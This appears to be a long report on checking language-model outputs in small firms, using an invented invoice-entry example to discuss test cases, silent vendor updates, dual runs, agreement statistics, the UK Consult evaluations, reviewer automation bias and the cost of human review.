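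Other model changes cause no failure that would reveal them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine companies that sell access to their models disclose about changes. All nine offer version-specific names, but only two publish a central list of the version each general name currently refers to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses the exact version behind it, so an employee who pastes invoices into a chat window can record only the date and the name on the screen.

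Faults in a vendor's equipment can degrade outputs even when a firm requests a fixed model version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters, and the company took too long to notice the problems. According to Chishti and colleagues, up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A customer who ran one or two test cases once could easily have missed such a fault.

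The software around a model can also change. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened its coding tool, Claude Code, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company's programming interface was not affected. Users complained for six weeks, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the problems they described varied widely because each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time. A firm that worked in one of these products but tested through the programming interface would have found nothing wrong. Test cases therefore need to run in the same product, with the same settings, as the real work.

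*AI Assurance* (2026) recommends rerunning tests continuously, because monitoring tools that check only for crashes and delays miss a small, steady decline in quality. In its example, a travel assistant that has always listed non-stop flights first occasionally stops doing so after an unannounced update. For a small firm, a weekly run may be enough. A single new failure doesn't prove that the vendor changed anything. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, and they suspected an unannounced change. But their repeated runs also varied, so chance could explain the failure. Running the failed case ten more times would help distinguish a change from chance.

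The inputs can also change. A large supplier may redesign its invoice, or the firm may buy a new scanner or start trading in another country. The stored cases will still pass because they contain only invoices from before the change. *RADE* therefore recommends testing each update on a fresh set of inputs as well as the permanent one. The invoice firm could add ten recent invoices every month, chosen from new suppliers and layouts.

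When a rule changes, the reference answers based on it become wrong. If the government changes the tax treatment of foreign services in January, a model that still applies December's rule will pass the old test cases, while one that applies the new rule will fail. Someone who keeps up with the tax rules has to be responsible for the reference answers and correct them on the day the rule changes.

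### What teams with deployed systems do

There is little direct evidence on how many organizations without AI specialists keep fixed test cases. In the British government's interviews, only a few firms had any set procedure for checking outputs. The best evidence on testing comes from technical teams. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out several steps of a task. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot.

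Of the 20 teams, 15 had no set of tasks with known correct answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B tests, in which some users get one version and some another. Only 31 survey respondents answered the question about how they checked outputs. Of these, 74% said people checked them, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks and warn against treating their figures as estimates of how common a practice is.

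These teams had engineers, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the missing test sets. Some worked in fields such as insurance, where no public data existed and experts had to write every case. One team spent months on its first 40 or so cases and six more months reaching about 100. A team that builds voice agents found a common test set impractical because it customizes the agents so heavily for each client. Three others struggled to fit their agents into their existing automated tests because the outputs varied and were hard for a program to judge.

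Invoice entry has few of these difficulties. The firm has thousands of past cases, and most fields have one right answer that a spreadsheet can compare with the model's output. The five teams that did build test sets mostly used methods a small firm could copy. Four drew on material they already had, such as old support tickets and system logs. Teams commonly started with a small set and added cases from real use, with experts checking the additions. One team kept an old model running beside the new one because the update could break its workflow.

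### What spreadsheet research adds

People without software training built their own business tools long before language models, often in spreadsheets. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) reviews the research on these users. A teacher might build a spreadsheet to save time on grading, but it needs testing and debugging just as a professional's program does.

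Raymond Panko, who has collected studies of spreadsheet errors for decades, reviewed 13 studies of spreadsheets in actual use. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that 94% of the 88 spreadsheets contained at least one error. The error rate for single cells is much lower, averaging 3.9% in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016). But if a result depends on 50 cells, and each independently has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, there is an 86% chance that at least one is wrong. According to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), field audits found that significant errors were very widespread, but that only about 5% of spreadsheets had "show stopper" errors.

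Several findings about spreadsheet errors also apply to language models. A spreadsheet mistake tends to spread when somebody copies the formula, and an audit of 50 spreadsheets found that one mistake affected about ten cells on average. Similarly, a rule missing from a model's instructions affects every invoice the rule should cover. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes an experiment in which business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet work had error rates similar to those of beginners. In another experiment, people working alone got 5.6% of cells wrong, pairs 3.8% and groups of four 1.9%, which is a reason to have more than one person agree on the reference answers. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) adds that people doing any non-trivial mental task nearly always have an undetected error rate of a few percent. At 2%, one person writing answers for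 140 invoices would get about three wrong.

Spreadsheets differ from language models in other ways too. Spreadsheet cells feed into each other, so one wrong cell can spoil the final result, whereas a misread invoice doesn't make the next invoice wrong. A formula also gives the same result for the same numbers until somebody edits it. A firm that tested a spreadsheet in January can still rely on the test in June if nobody has edited the file and the rules are the same, but the vendor of a language model may have changed it several times in those months.

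An auditor can click on a spreadsheet cell and read the formula that produced a wrong figure. A firm using a language model can read its own instructions and notice that a rule is missing, but it can't tell from them how the model will apply the rule once somebody adds it. To find out, the firm has to run the foreign invoices again.

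## Dual runs alongside the old process

When a company changes its payroll system, it often calculates everyone's pay on both the old and the new system for a few pay periods and compares the results before relying on the new one. A firm can test a language model in the same way. Unlike fixed test cases, a dual run needs no reference answers in advance, and it uses whatever work arrives, including kinds of item that nobody thought to list. At the invented invoice firm it would have four steps:

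1. The clerks and the model process the same invoices, and neither sees the other's entries. Only the clerks' entries go into the ledger.
2. A spreadsheet lists every field on which the two differ.
3. A third person settles each disagreement by consulting the invoice and the tax rules.
4. The firm switches to the model when the results meet a rule that it wrote down before the run began.

Clinical researchers have long used a two-person version of this, called double data entry. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) define it as two people entering the same form independently while a third resolves any discrepancies. For *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil*, health professionals typed in the questionnaires, and a technical team scanned the same sheets with software that reads marked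 answers. The first comparison, made after 10% of the sample, found inconsistencies in 2.67% of answers, which the researchers resolved by checking the paper questionnaires.

Canada's government introduced a new payroll system, Phoenix, to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). It planned a similar pilot, in which one department would try Phoenix while the old system still handled its pay, but executives cancelled the pilot in June 2015, according to a House of Commons of Canada report. Phoenix then failed to pay tens of thousands of employees correctly and on time. The pilot might not have prevented this, because a fifth of the 81 functions that the auditors reviewed had already failed a test, and the government launched Phoenix without retesting them.

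### Keeping the two sides apart

In many trials, staff don't write their own answer before seeing the model's. They correct the model's answer if they disagree, and the firm counts every uncorrected answer as a success. This is quicker to organize, but the person's judgment is no longer independent of the model's answer.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing a model's labels affects the labels people choose. They had online workers label 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, with five workers per quote. Some workers saw only the quote, and others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The researchers scored GPT-4's labels against the workers' majority labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed labels and wrongly added ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the workers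 who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against those who had seen the suggestions as text.

The suggestions also changed the workers' apparent findings. The majority labelled four quotes as being about basing vaccine decisions on data when they had no suggestions, and 19 when they did. These workers were not experts and the labels were open to interpretation, so a clerk copying a printed amount would probably be harder to sway, but a clerk unsure of the tax rule for foreign suppliers might be no harder to sway than they were.

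Even for plain numbers, checking an entry by eye is less reliable than entering it again. *Unreliable numbers* cites data-entry experiments in which visual checking resulted in 30 times more errors than double entry.

The model's answers can also become less independent gradually. Macnamara (2026), in a commentary on using models to extract data from research papers, warns that repeatedly revising the instructions can make the model's coding less independent. If the invoice firm rewrites its instructions until the model agrees with the clerks, it may be teaching the model to repeat the clerks' mistakes. The firm should revise the instructions only after the third person has decided that the model was wrong.

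The third person should not know which entry came from the model. The spreadsheet can label the two entries A and B and shuffle them on every row. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) used a blind comparison like this, in which evaluators chose between labels written by people and by a model, and preferred the model's 61% of the time. The third person should also write down why the entries differed. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) recorded a reason for every disagreement between people and models and grouped the reasons into themes. At the invoice firm, five rows marked "foreign supplier, domestic tax code" would point to a missing rule.

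### What 1,000 invoices would show

Suppose the firm runs both processes on 1,000 invoices, five of them from foreign suppliers. The model misreads ten amounts and gives all five foreign invoices the wrong tax code, so it makes 15 errors. The clerks make ten. If the model's errors and the clerks' errors are independent, they will almost never fall on the same invoice (the expected number of overlaps is 1,000 × 0.015 × 0.01, or 0.15), so the list will contain about 25 disagreements. Settling them takes about four hours at ten minutes each.

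Suppose the clerks, besides their ten scattered errors, have always used the same wrong code for foreign suppliers. If the model's five errors use that same code, those invoices never appear on the list of disagreements.

| | Clerks know the foreign rule | Clerks make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 15 | 15 |
| Clerks' errors | 10 | 15 |
| Disagreements to settle | 25 | 20 |
| Model's errors on the list | 15 | 10 |
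| Model's apparent accuracy | 98.5% | 99.0% |

In the second case, the third person finds ten errors on each side, and the firm correctly concludes that the model is as good as its clerks, but both are wrong on every foreign invoice. Their errors are quite likely to overlap like this if someone wrote the model's instructions by asking the clerks what they do, or gave the model old ledger entries as examples. Random errors can overlap too, because a smudged 7 is hard for both the clerks and the model to read.

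The remedy is to also check some of the invoices on which the two processes agree. Someone who knows the tax rules, and did not learn them from the clerks, could look at a few of each kind. Here, five foreign invoices would be enough to expose the fault.

### Why raw agreement flatters a model

The percentage of items on which the model and the clerks agree is a misleading summary of a dual run when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose the clerks correctly give 995 invoices the domestic tax code and five the foreign code, while the model gives all 1,000 the domestic code. They agree on 99.5% of the tax codes, even though the model has miscoded every invoice from a foreign supplier.

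Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept using the answers in the same proportions but paid no attention to the items. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the tax codes, pₑ is 0.995 × 1 for the domestic code plus 0.005 × 0 for the foreign code, which makes 0.995. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

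Most cases are less extreme. Suppose staff and a model each mark 50 of 1,000 customer emails as complaints, but only 25 of the emails they mark are the same. They disagree on 50 emails, so raw agreement is 95%. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905, and kappa is 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47. Kappa is a fairer measure than raw agreement here because the model missed half of the emails that staff marked as complaints.

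Kappa depends on how common each category is, so a pass mark that suits one task may not suit another. If half of all emails were complaints, the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90. Kappa adds little for invoice amounts, because two people would hardly ever both write down $1,437.20 by chance. It also can't detect shared mistakes. Garza and colleagues note more generally that measures of agreement may differ substantially from measures of accuracy.

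### How often people get it wrong

A firm that treated its clerks' entries as the reference answers would count all 25 disagreements as model errors and put the model's accuracy at 97.5% instead of 98.5%. To avoid this, the firm has to measure the clerks' errors too, which it can do using the third person's decisions.

The best figures on how often people make mistakes in such work come from clinical research. Garza and colleagues pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008.

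| Method | Share of fields wrong |
|---|---|
| One person typing from a structured form | 0.29% |
| Two people typing, a third settling differences | 0.14% |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% |
| Finding and copying data from medical records | 6.57% |

Typing from a form is like entering an amount from a clearly printed invoice. If an invoice has four fields and a clerk gets each wrong 0.29% of the time, about 1.2% of invoices will contain an error, which is close to the invented clerks' 1%. People make errors far more often when they have to search a document and interpret it. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimated error rate of about 30% for one person extracting data from research articles, regardless of experience, although that estimate counted any small discrepancy as an error.

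Published average error rates can't replace a firm's own measurement. In *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, four sites entered their data twice, and the share of entries with errors ranged from about 0.02% to 2.12%. A model that matched staff at the worst site would make about a hundred times as many errors as staff at the best. The error rate also depends on the unit counted. Volunteers who keyed surveys twice for *Validation and psychometric properties of the commitment to hip protectors (C-HiP) index* had an overall error rate of 1.02%, but 84% of the surveys had at least one discrepancy.

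Some tasks have no single right answer for a third person to find. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), people and GPT-5 sorted survey answers into groups. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 means identical groupings, agreement among the people was 0.68, and agreement among GPT-5's own outputs was 0.76. A firm can't expect a model to match one employee's sorting more closely than another employee would, so it makes sense to compare how much the model differs from employees with how much employees differ from one another.

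### The UK government's Consult evaluations

Private firms rarely publish the results of dual runs. They have little reason to disclose their clerks' error rates, and most results probably stay in internal spreadsheets. The fullest public figures come from the British government, which has compared its Consult tool with human reviewers on several consultations.

Consult sorts free-text answers from the public. It proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model assigns each answer to one or more themes. The Incubator for AI, a technical team within government, built the tool and, except where noted, ran the evaluations described here.

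The first live test, in March 2025, used a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures. Six officials divided the answers among themselves (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *Consult Evaluation*). They saw each answer with Consult's themes already ticked and changed any themes that seemed wrong. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of answers, and Consult's F1 score was 0.76. In an earlier, unpublished evaluation, two reviewers had scored 0.81 against each other. The live test was not a dual run, because the officials saw Consult's themes first. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues suggests that this could produce a much higher score than a blind comparison would.

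Even so, the officials' changes followed patterns that don't show in the average. The officials used the label "Other", for answers that fitted no listed theme, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Some of those 793 were mistakes by officials who had forgotten that a suitable theme existed, but Makinson and colleagues acknowledge that Consult struggled to spot missing themes. They also report that the changes had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked, but in their example question the top two themes swapped places. Consult put theme A first, by 318 answers to 277, and the officials put theme B first, by 329 to 250.

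A later, much larger evaluation used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that pairs of reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of answers, with an F1 score of 0.710. In a second phase, single reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of a different set of answers, with an F1 score of 0.816. The Incubator concludes that Consult's themes matched the reviewers' choices more closely than the reviewers' choices matched each other.

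That result is hard to interpret because these reviewers also began with Consult's themes ticked. Suppose two reviewers each independently change the themes on 27% of the answers. Each then matches Consult on 73%, but both keep Consult's themes on only 53% (0.73²). Unless they often make the same change, they will match each other less often than they match Consult, even if most of their changes are a matter of taste. The experts had also revised the themes between the two phases, which may have made the second phase easier.

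Scores varied widely between phases for a separate set of answers, sent in through a campaign website. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, it scored about 0.86 against a single reviewer. The Incubator for AI calls the findings encouraging, but the increase could also come from different reviewers, different answers or changed themes.

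The third case is the Independent Water Commission, which received more than 50,000 responses to its call for evidence on water regulation. The commission compared Consult with human reviewers on a sample before accepting its use (Independent Water Commission, 2025). It also had policy experts read the long submissions from companies and regulators individually. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 when Consult is compared with two groups of experts, and 0.74 when the groups are compared with each other. Sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

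The announcement's most striking comparison is less sound, because Consult had two chances to match and the groups had only one. Consult reportedly agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. A tool that matched each group only 55% of the time, independently, would match at least one of them about 80% of the time (1 − 0.45²).

None of these evaluations reports a pass mark fixed in advance. Makinson and colleagues judged their F1 score of 0.76 against widely differing rules of thumb for a "good" score. After that first trial, the UK government announced that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reviewing every response, though they would still check the themes and how Consult had sorted responses into them. The Scottish officials had also wanted to stop checking everything, but said they first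 needed more confidence in the sorting. A blind test would have been a better basis for the decision. Two groups of officials would sort the same few hundred answers with no themes ticked in advance, and the department would compare Consult with each group and the groups with each other.

### How long to run both processes

A run of 1,000 invoices is long enough to expose the tax-code fault, since a random sample of that size has less than a 1% chance of including no foreign invoice. It is too short to show whether the model or the clerks are more accurate overall. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 errors to 10 about 42% of the time. Over a month of 10,000 invoices, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 150 to 100 only about 0.2% of the time.

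Rare items require a longer run. If one invoice in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, the firm needs about 3,000 invoices to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A run can also miss seasonal items, however many invoices it covers. For example, a run in March won't include the annual insurance bill that arrives in December. The firm can partly make up for this by giving the model last December's invoices and comparing its entries with the ledger. The clerks made the ledger entries without seeing the model's, so the comparison is still blind, and the only extra work is settling disagreements.

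People also need time to get used to a new procedure. In a vaccine trial in the Philippines, error rates under double data entry took six to seven months to stabilize and varied considerably by type of form, according to *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial*. Experienced invoice clerks should need much less time. But if the firm changes the model's instructions during the dual run, it should start counting again, because the earlier results come from a process it no longer uses.

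A workable rule might allow the switch only after a dual run of at least 3,000 invoices that includes a quarter-end. The model would have to make no more errors than the clerks, and no group of its errors could share an uncorrected cause. The model in the example would fail the last condition until somebody added the foreign tax rule.

Running both processes indefinitely would cancel the savings. The clinical trials unit described in *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* entered data only once because it had concluded that, with automatic checks in place, entering it twice doubled the time and cost but improved accuracy only slightly.

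Once the clerks stop, however, the firm has nothing to compare the model with. The dual run's results apply to the model, instructions and suppliers the firm had at the time, any of which may change the following month. DWP had a small version of this problem because it started sorting answers before its consultation closed, and later answers might have differed. After the close, single reviewers checked another 200 answers to each question, and Consult's F1 score was 0.849.

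The invoice firm could keep a small dual run going by having a clerk enter 50 random invoices a month, plus a few of each rare kind, without seeing the model's entries. The firm has to choose that clerk before it moves everyone to other work.

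## Human review of every output

Once the invoice firm's clerks stop entering invoices, the firm can keep some of them on to check each of the model's entries before it reaches the ledger. This full review takes less work than a dual run, but it is a weaker check because the reviewer sees the model's answer first. In experiments, reviewers have missed from a fifth to three-quarters of the errors, depending on the task and the kind of error.

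### What a reviewer has to do

A model might enter a foreign supplier's $1,900 invoice with the domestic tax code. The reviewer has to decide what to check, find the evidence, compare it with the entry, correct any differences and decide when to stop. The amount is on the invoice, but to confirm the tax code the reviewer has to consult a tax guide or ask a colleague. A reviewer who checks every amount correctly but never thinks to check the tax codes will approve every wrong code.

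Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded where reviewers go wrong. They gave 36 people with basic programming skills six short tasks each, in which an AI agent wrote the code. Participants knew that the automatic checks shown on the screen covered only basic functions. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed the checks, and in two it passed them but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers traced what participants did about 71 of these silent defects.

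| What the participant did | Defects |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by less targeted means, for a total of 28, or 39%. Nearly everyone checked something, but many checked the wrong thing. In 23 cases, the participant only reran a supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, a program meant to total a member's charges ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should then be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not have. Similarly, a reviewer can't find a wrong tax code by adding up the lines of a foreign invoice.

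Reviewers also find it hard to know when to stop checking. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, points out in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that people generally know when they have finished creating something, but people who are checking don't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

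Participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, so a manager will learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. The 39% figure is specific to these tasks, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest one and 8% in the hardest. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, but participants who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

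### Why approving differs from producing

A reviewer can click "approve" without looking at the invoice, whereas a clerk who types an amount has to read it first. The ledger won't show whether the reviewer checked the invoice.

Even when reviewers do look at an output, checking it is a different mental task from writing it. Feigh cites an analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read, and other research showing that people find easily read material more believable. A model's entries are easy to read. Expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers from these effects. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

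Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's answer despite evidence against it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) borrows four explanations from research on how survey staff check each other's coding. People save mental effort, rely on rules of thumb, trust sources that seem familiar or competent, and expect a system to behave logically. The last explanation fits systematic errors especially well, because a reviewer who sees the same wrong tax code on every foreign invoice may take the consistency as a sign that the model is following a rule. People may also do the opposite and avoid an algorithm after watching it make a mistake, even when it outperforms them.

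People who see a model's answers while reviewing its work may be less likely to catch its mistakes. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They took the most common answer among three people as the group's answer. On questions that the model got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups that saw up to three candidate answers from the model were right 20.6% of the time. On questions that the model got right, the assisted groups did 7.3 percentage points better than the unaided ones. These differences nearly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy at 62.5% without assistance and 61.7% with it. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference.

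### When correcting takes more effort than approving

*Bias in the Loop* tested whether people correct fewer errors when each correction takes extra work. The researchers recruited 2,784 people online in the United States and showed each person ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure with the words "according to the AI" appeared above each table, and the participant had to mark it correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand so that they could control which were wrong, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same task.

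They randomly assigned participants to eight groups, which combined three variations:

- Half the participants had to type the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect, and the other half only had to mark it.
- For half, the first three figures were all right, and for the other half they were all wrong.
- Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, by finishing in the most accurate 10%.

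The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. Participants who had to type a replacement made significantly fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong figures. Beck and colleagues describe this as a weak tendency. They also rejected fewer of the right figures, so the extra typing made participants more inclined to answer "correct" whether the figure was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the typing requirement no longer made a significant difference to accuracy after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age, attitude to AI and time spent.

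On many review screens, approving an output takes one click, while correcting it means opening the entry, finding the right value and typing it in. This difference in effort matters to a firm when a missed error does more harm than a needless correction.

The other two variations had no meaningful effect. Participants who had just seen three wrong figures were no better at judging the next seven, and the bonus did not improve accuracy, although it may have been too small or too hard to win.

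The kind of error made a much bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confusing two digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. A misread amount on an invoice resembles the first kind of error and a wrong tax code resembles the last, so a firm that measured its reviewers' catch rate on misread amounts would probably overestimate how many wrong tax codes they find.

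A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes toward AI and automation. The more skeptical ones were more accurate overall. They accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. This is a correlation, but it is a reason to hesitate before making a firm's most enthusiastic AI user its only reviewer.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggested figures, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the figures caused. The participants were also not tax specialists, but the reviewers in a firm without AI staff may not know much about tax rules either.

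### Accountants and confidence scores

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants. They also worked with a company that makes AI accounting software to analyze hundreds of thousands of transaction entries from 79 small and midsize firms. The software suggests a category for each transaction and gives a confidence score.

*AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants tended to step in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its suggestions even when it had flagged them as uncertain. The juniors also gained less from using the software. As a reason, MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* says only that experienced accountants may be better at interpreting the software's confidence scores. It adds that accountants in general tended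 to follow the software's suggestions on uncertain transactions. Choi and Xie did not assign seniority, so differences in clients or workload could explain part of the gap.

In the study, accountants who used the software closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, shifted about 8.5% of their time from routine entry to other work, and kept more detailed ledgers. But a more detailed ledger is not necessarily more accurate, and 62% of the surveyed accountants worried about errors.

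Reviewing only outputs with low confidence scores is a sensible use of a reviewer's time, but it catches only the errors that receive low scores. If the invoice firm's model has no rule for foreign suppliers, it may give every foreign invoice the domestic code with a high score, and even an experienced accountant who relied on the scores would not check them. Wu and Xiao's tests with redefined words point to the same risk, since low stated confidence identified the errors about as well as chance.

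### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Feigh gives the example of airport screeners, who miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they can easily conclude that a rare threat isn't there.

With an error rate of 1.5%, a reviewer at the invoice firm comes across one error in every 67 invoices. At two minutes per invoice, that is about one every two hours. If a new model cuts the error rate to 0.15%, the reviewer will work for about 22 hours, or nearly three working days, between errors.

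*Looks Fine to Me* hints that alertness can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Adding reviewers does not always reduce missed errors if the firm goes by majority vote. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined the judgments of up to seven people who had labelled the same images. More judgments reduced misses in almost every condition, but not in one where only 10% of the images were positive cases. A majority vote increases misses when each reviewer is more likely than not to miss an error. If each of three reviewers independently misses an error 60% of the time, the majority misses it 65% of the time. The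 firm would do better to recheck an output whenever any reviewer objects, since all three would miss the error only 22% of the time (0.6³), although it would then have more false alarms to settle.

The effect reduces the benefit of a better model. Suppose the model makes 150 errors a month and the reviewer catches 70%, so 45 get through. A new model halves the errors to 75. If the catch rate stays at 70%, about 23 get through, but if it falls to 40%, 45 still do. Nobody knows how far it would fall in invoice work. But experiments on reviewers tend to contain far more errors than real work does. In *Bias in the Loop*, for example, four of the seven scored figures were wrong. The catch rates in these experiments are therefore probably higher than reviewers would achieve with a model that is right 98.5% of the time.

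### What reviewing costs

Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy people spend determining whether an AI's output is accurate and appropriate, and links to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. The problem is older than language models. In 1985, the cognitive engineer David Woods described a situation where automation has practical authority over a task while a person remains responsible for it. Part of the burden is motivational, because reviewers who find nothing wrong have nothing to show for their time. Another part is fixing any errors and checking the fixes. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found when fixing it took more work.

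Review time also limits how much time a model can save. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows that the speedup cannot exceed the time the task takes without the model, divided by the time spent instructing the model, waiting for it and checking its output. If a clerk needs three minutes to enter an invoice and two to review one, even an instant and perfect model makes the work at most 1.5 times as fast.

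OpenAI's GDPval, a test that compares models with industry experts on professional tasks, shows how much human review reduces the time a model saves. OpenAI's announcement said models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster" than the experts, but the GDPval paper put GPT-5's speedup at between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert had reviewed each output and redone the failures. Lijo calculates that reviewing time alone would limit GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times, even if every output were perfect. Newer models fail less often, so experts redo less work, but that limit rises only if reviewing gets faster.

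Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) surveyed 44 software practitioners in nine organizations for *The Illusion of Relief*. Respondents reported saving time but also spending effort on reviewing, correcting and verifying model outputs. The researchers could not determine whether total workload had gone up or down. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate student workers, and they call the effort of managing a model's failures "invisible labor".

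When the person who used the model doesn't check its output, a colleague often has to fix it. Surveys of rework use the term "workslop" for AI content that looks professional but isn't good enough to use. Scott's *The Workslop Crisis* reports that researchers from Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp found that around 40% of US workers had come across workslop, and that each instance took a colleague about two hours to rework. They estimated the loss at about $9 million for a company of 10,000 people. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes a survey in which 40% of workslop passed between peers and 18% went from staff to their managers. Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager’s Workload* found that managers were more likely than other staff to have redone work that relied too heavily on AI. Because the rework can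 fall to someone other than the person who used the model, *AI Debt* proposes measuring the savings from AI across a whole workflow.

These surveys are better evidence that extra work shifts to other people than of how much shifts. They rely on memory and on each person's idea of poor work, and Workday, which published Scott's article, sells business software. People can also misjudge how long their own work takes. In a randomized trial that Feigh cites, experienced software developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed they had been faster. The invoice firm can avoid relying on such estimates by timing a few hundred reviews.

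### When a review pays for itself

The firm can compare the cost of a review with the losses it prevents. Let p be the model's error rate, d the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss that the firm avoids by catching one error (after the cost of fixing it), and C the cost of one review. A review finds an error with probability p × d, so on average it saves p × d × L. Review pays when

p × d × L > C, or equivalently L > C / (p × d)

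Suppose a clerk paid $30 an hour spends two minutes on each review, at a cost of $1, and catches 70% of errors. If 1.5% of outputs contain an error, review saves money only when the average loss per error exceeds $1 / (0.015 × 0.7), or about $95. A firm with 10,000 outputs a month would spend $10,000 to catch 105 of the 150 errors.

The answer changes a good deal with the reviewer, the model and the invoices.

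| What the firm reviews | Error rate | Catch rate | Loss per error must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All invoices | 1.5% | 70% | $95 |
| All invoices, reviewer doesn't know the tax rule | 1.5% | 53% | $125 |
| All invoices, after a tenfold improvement in the model | 0.15% | 70% | $952 |
| Foreign invoices only, reviewer knows the tax rule | 100% | 70% | $1.43 |

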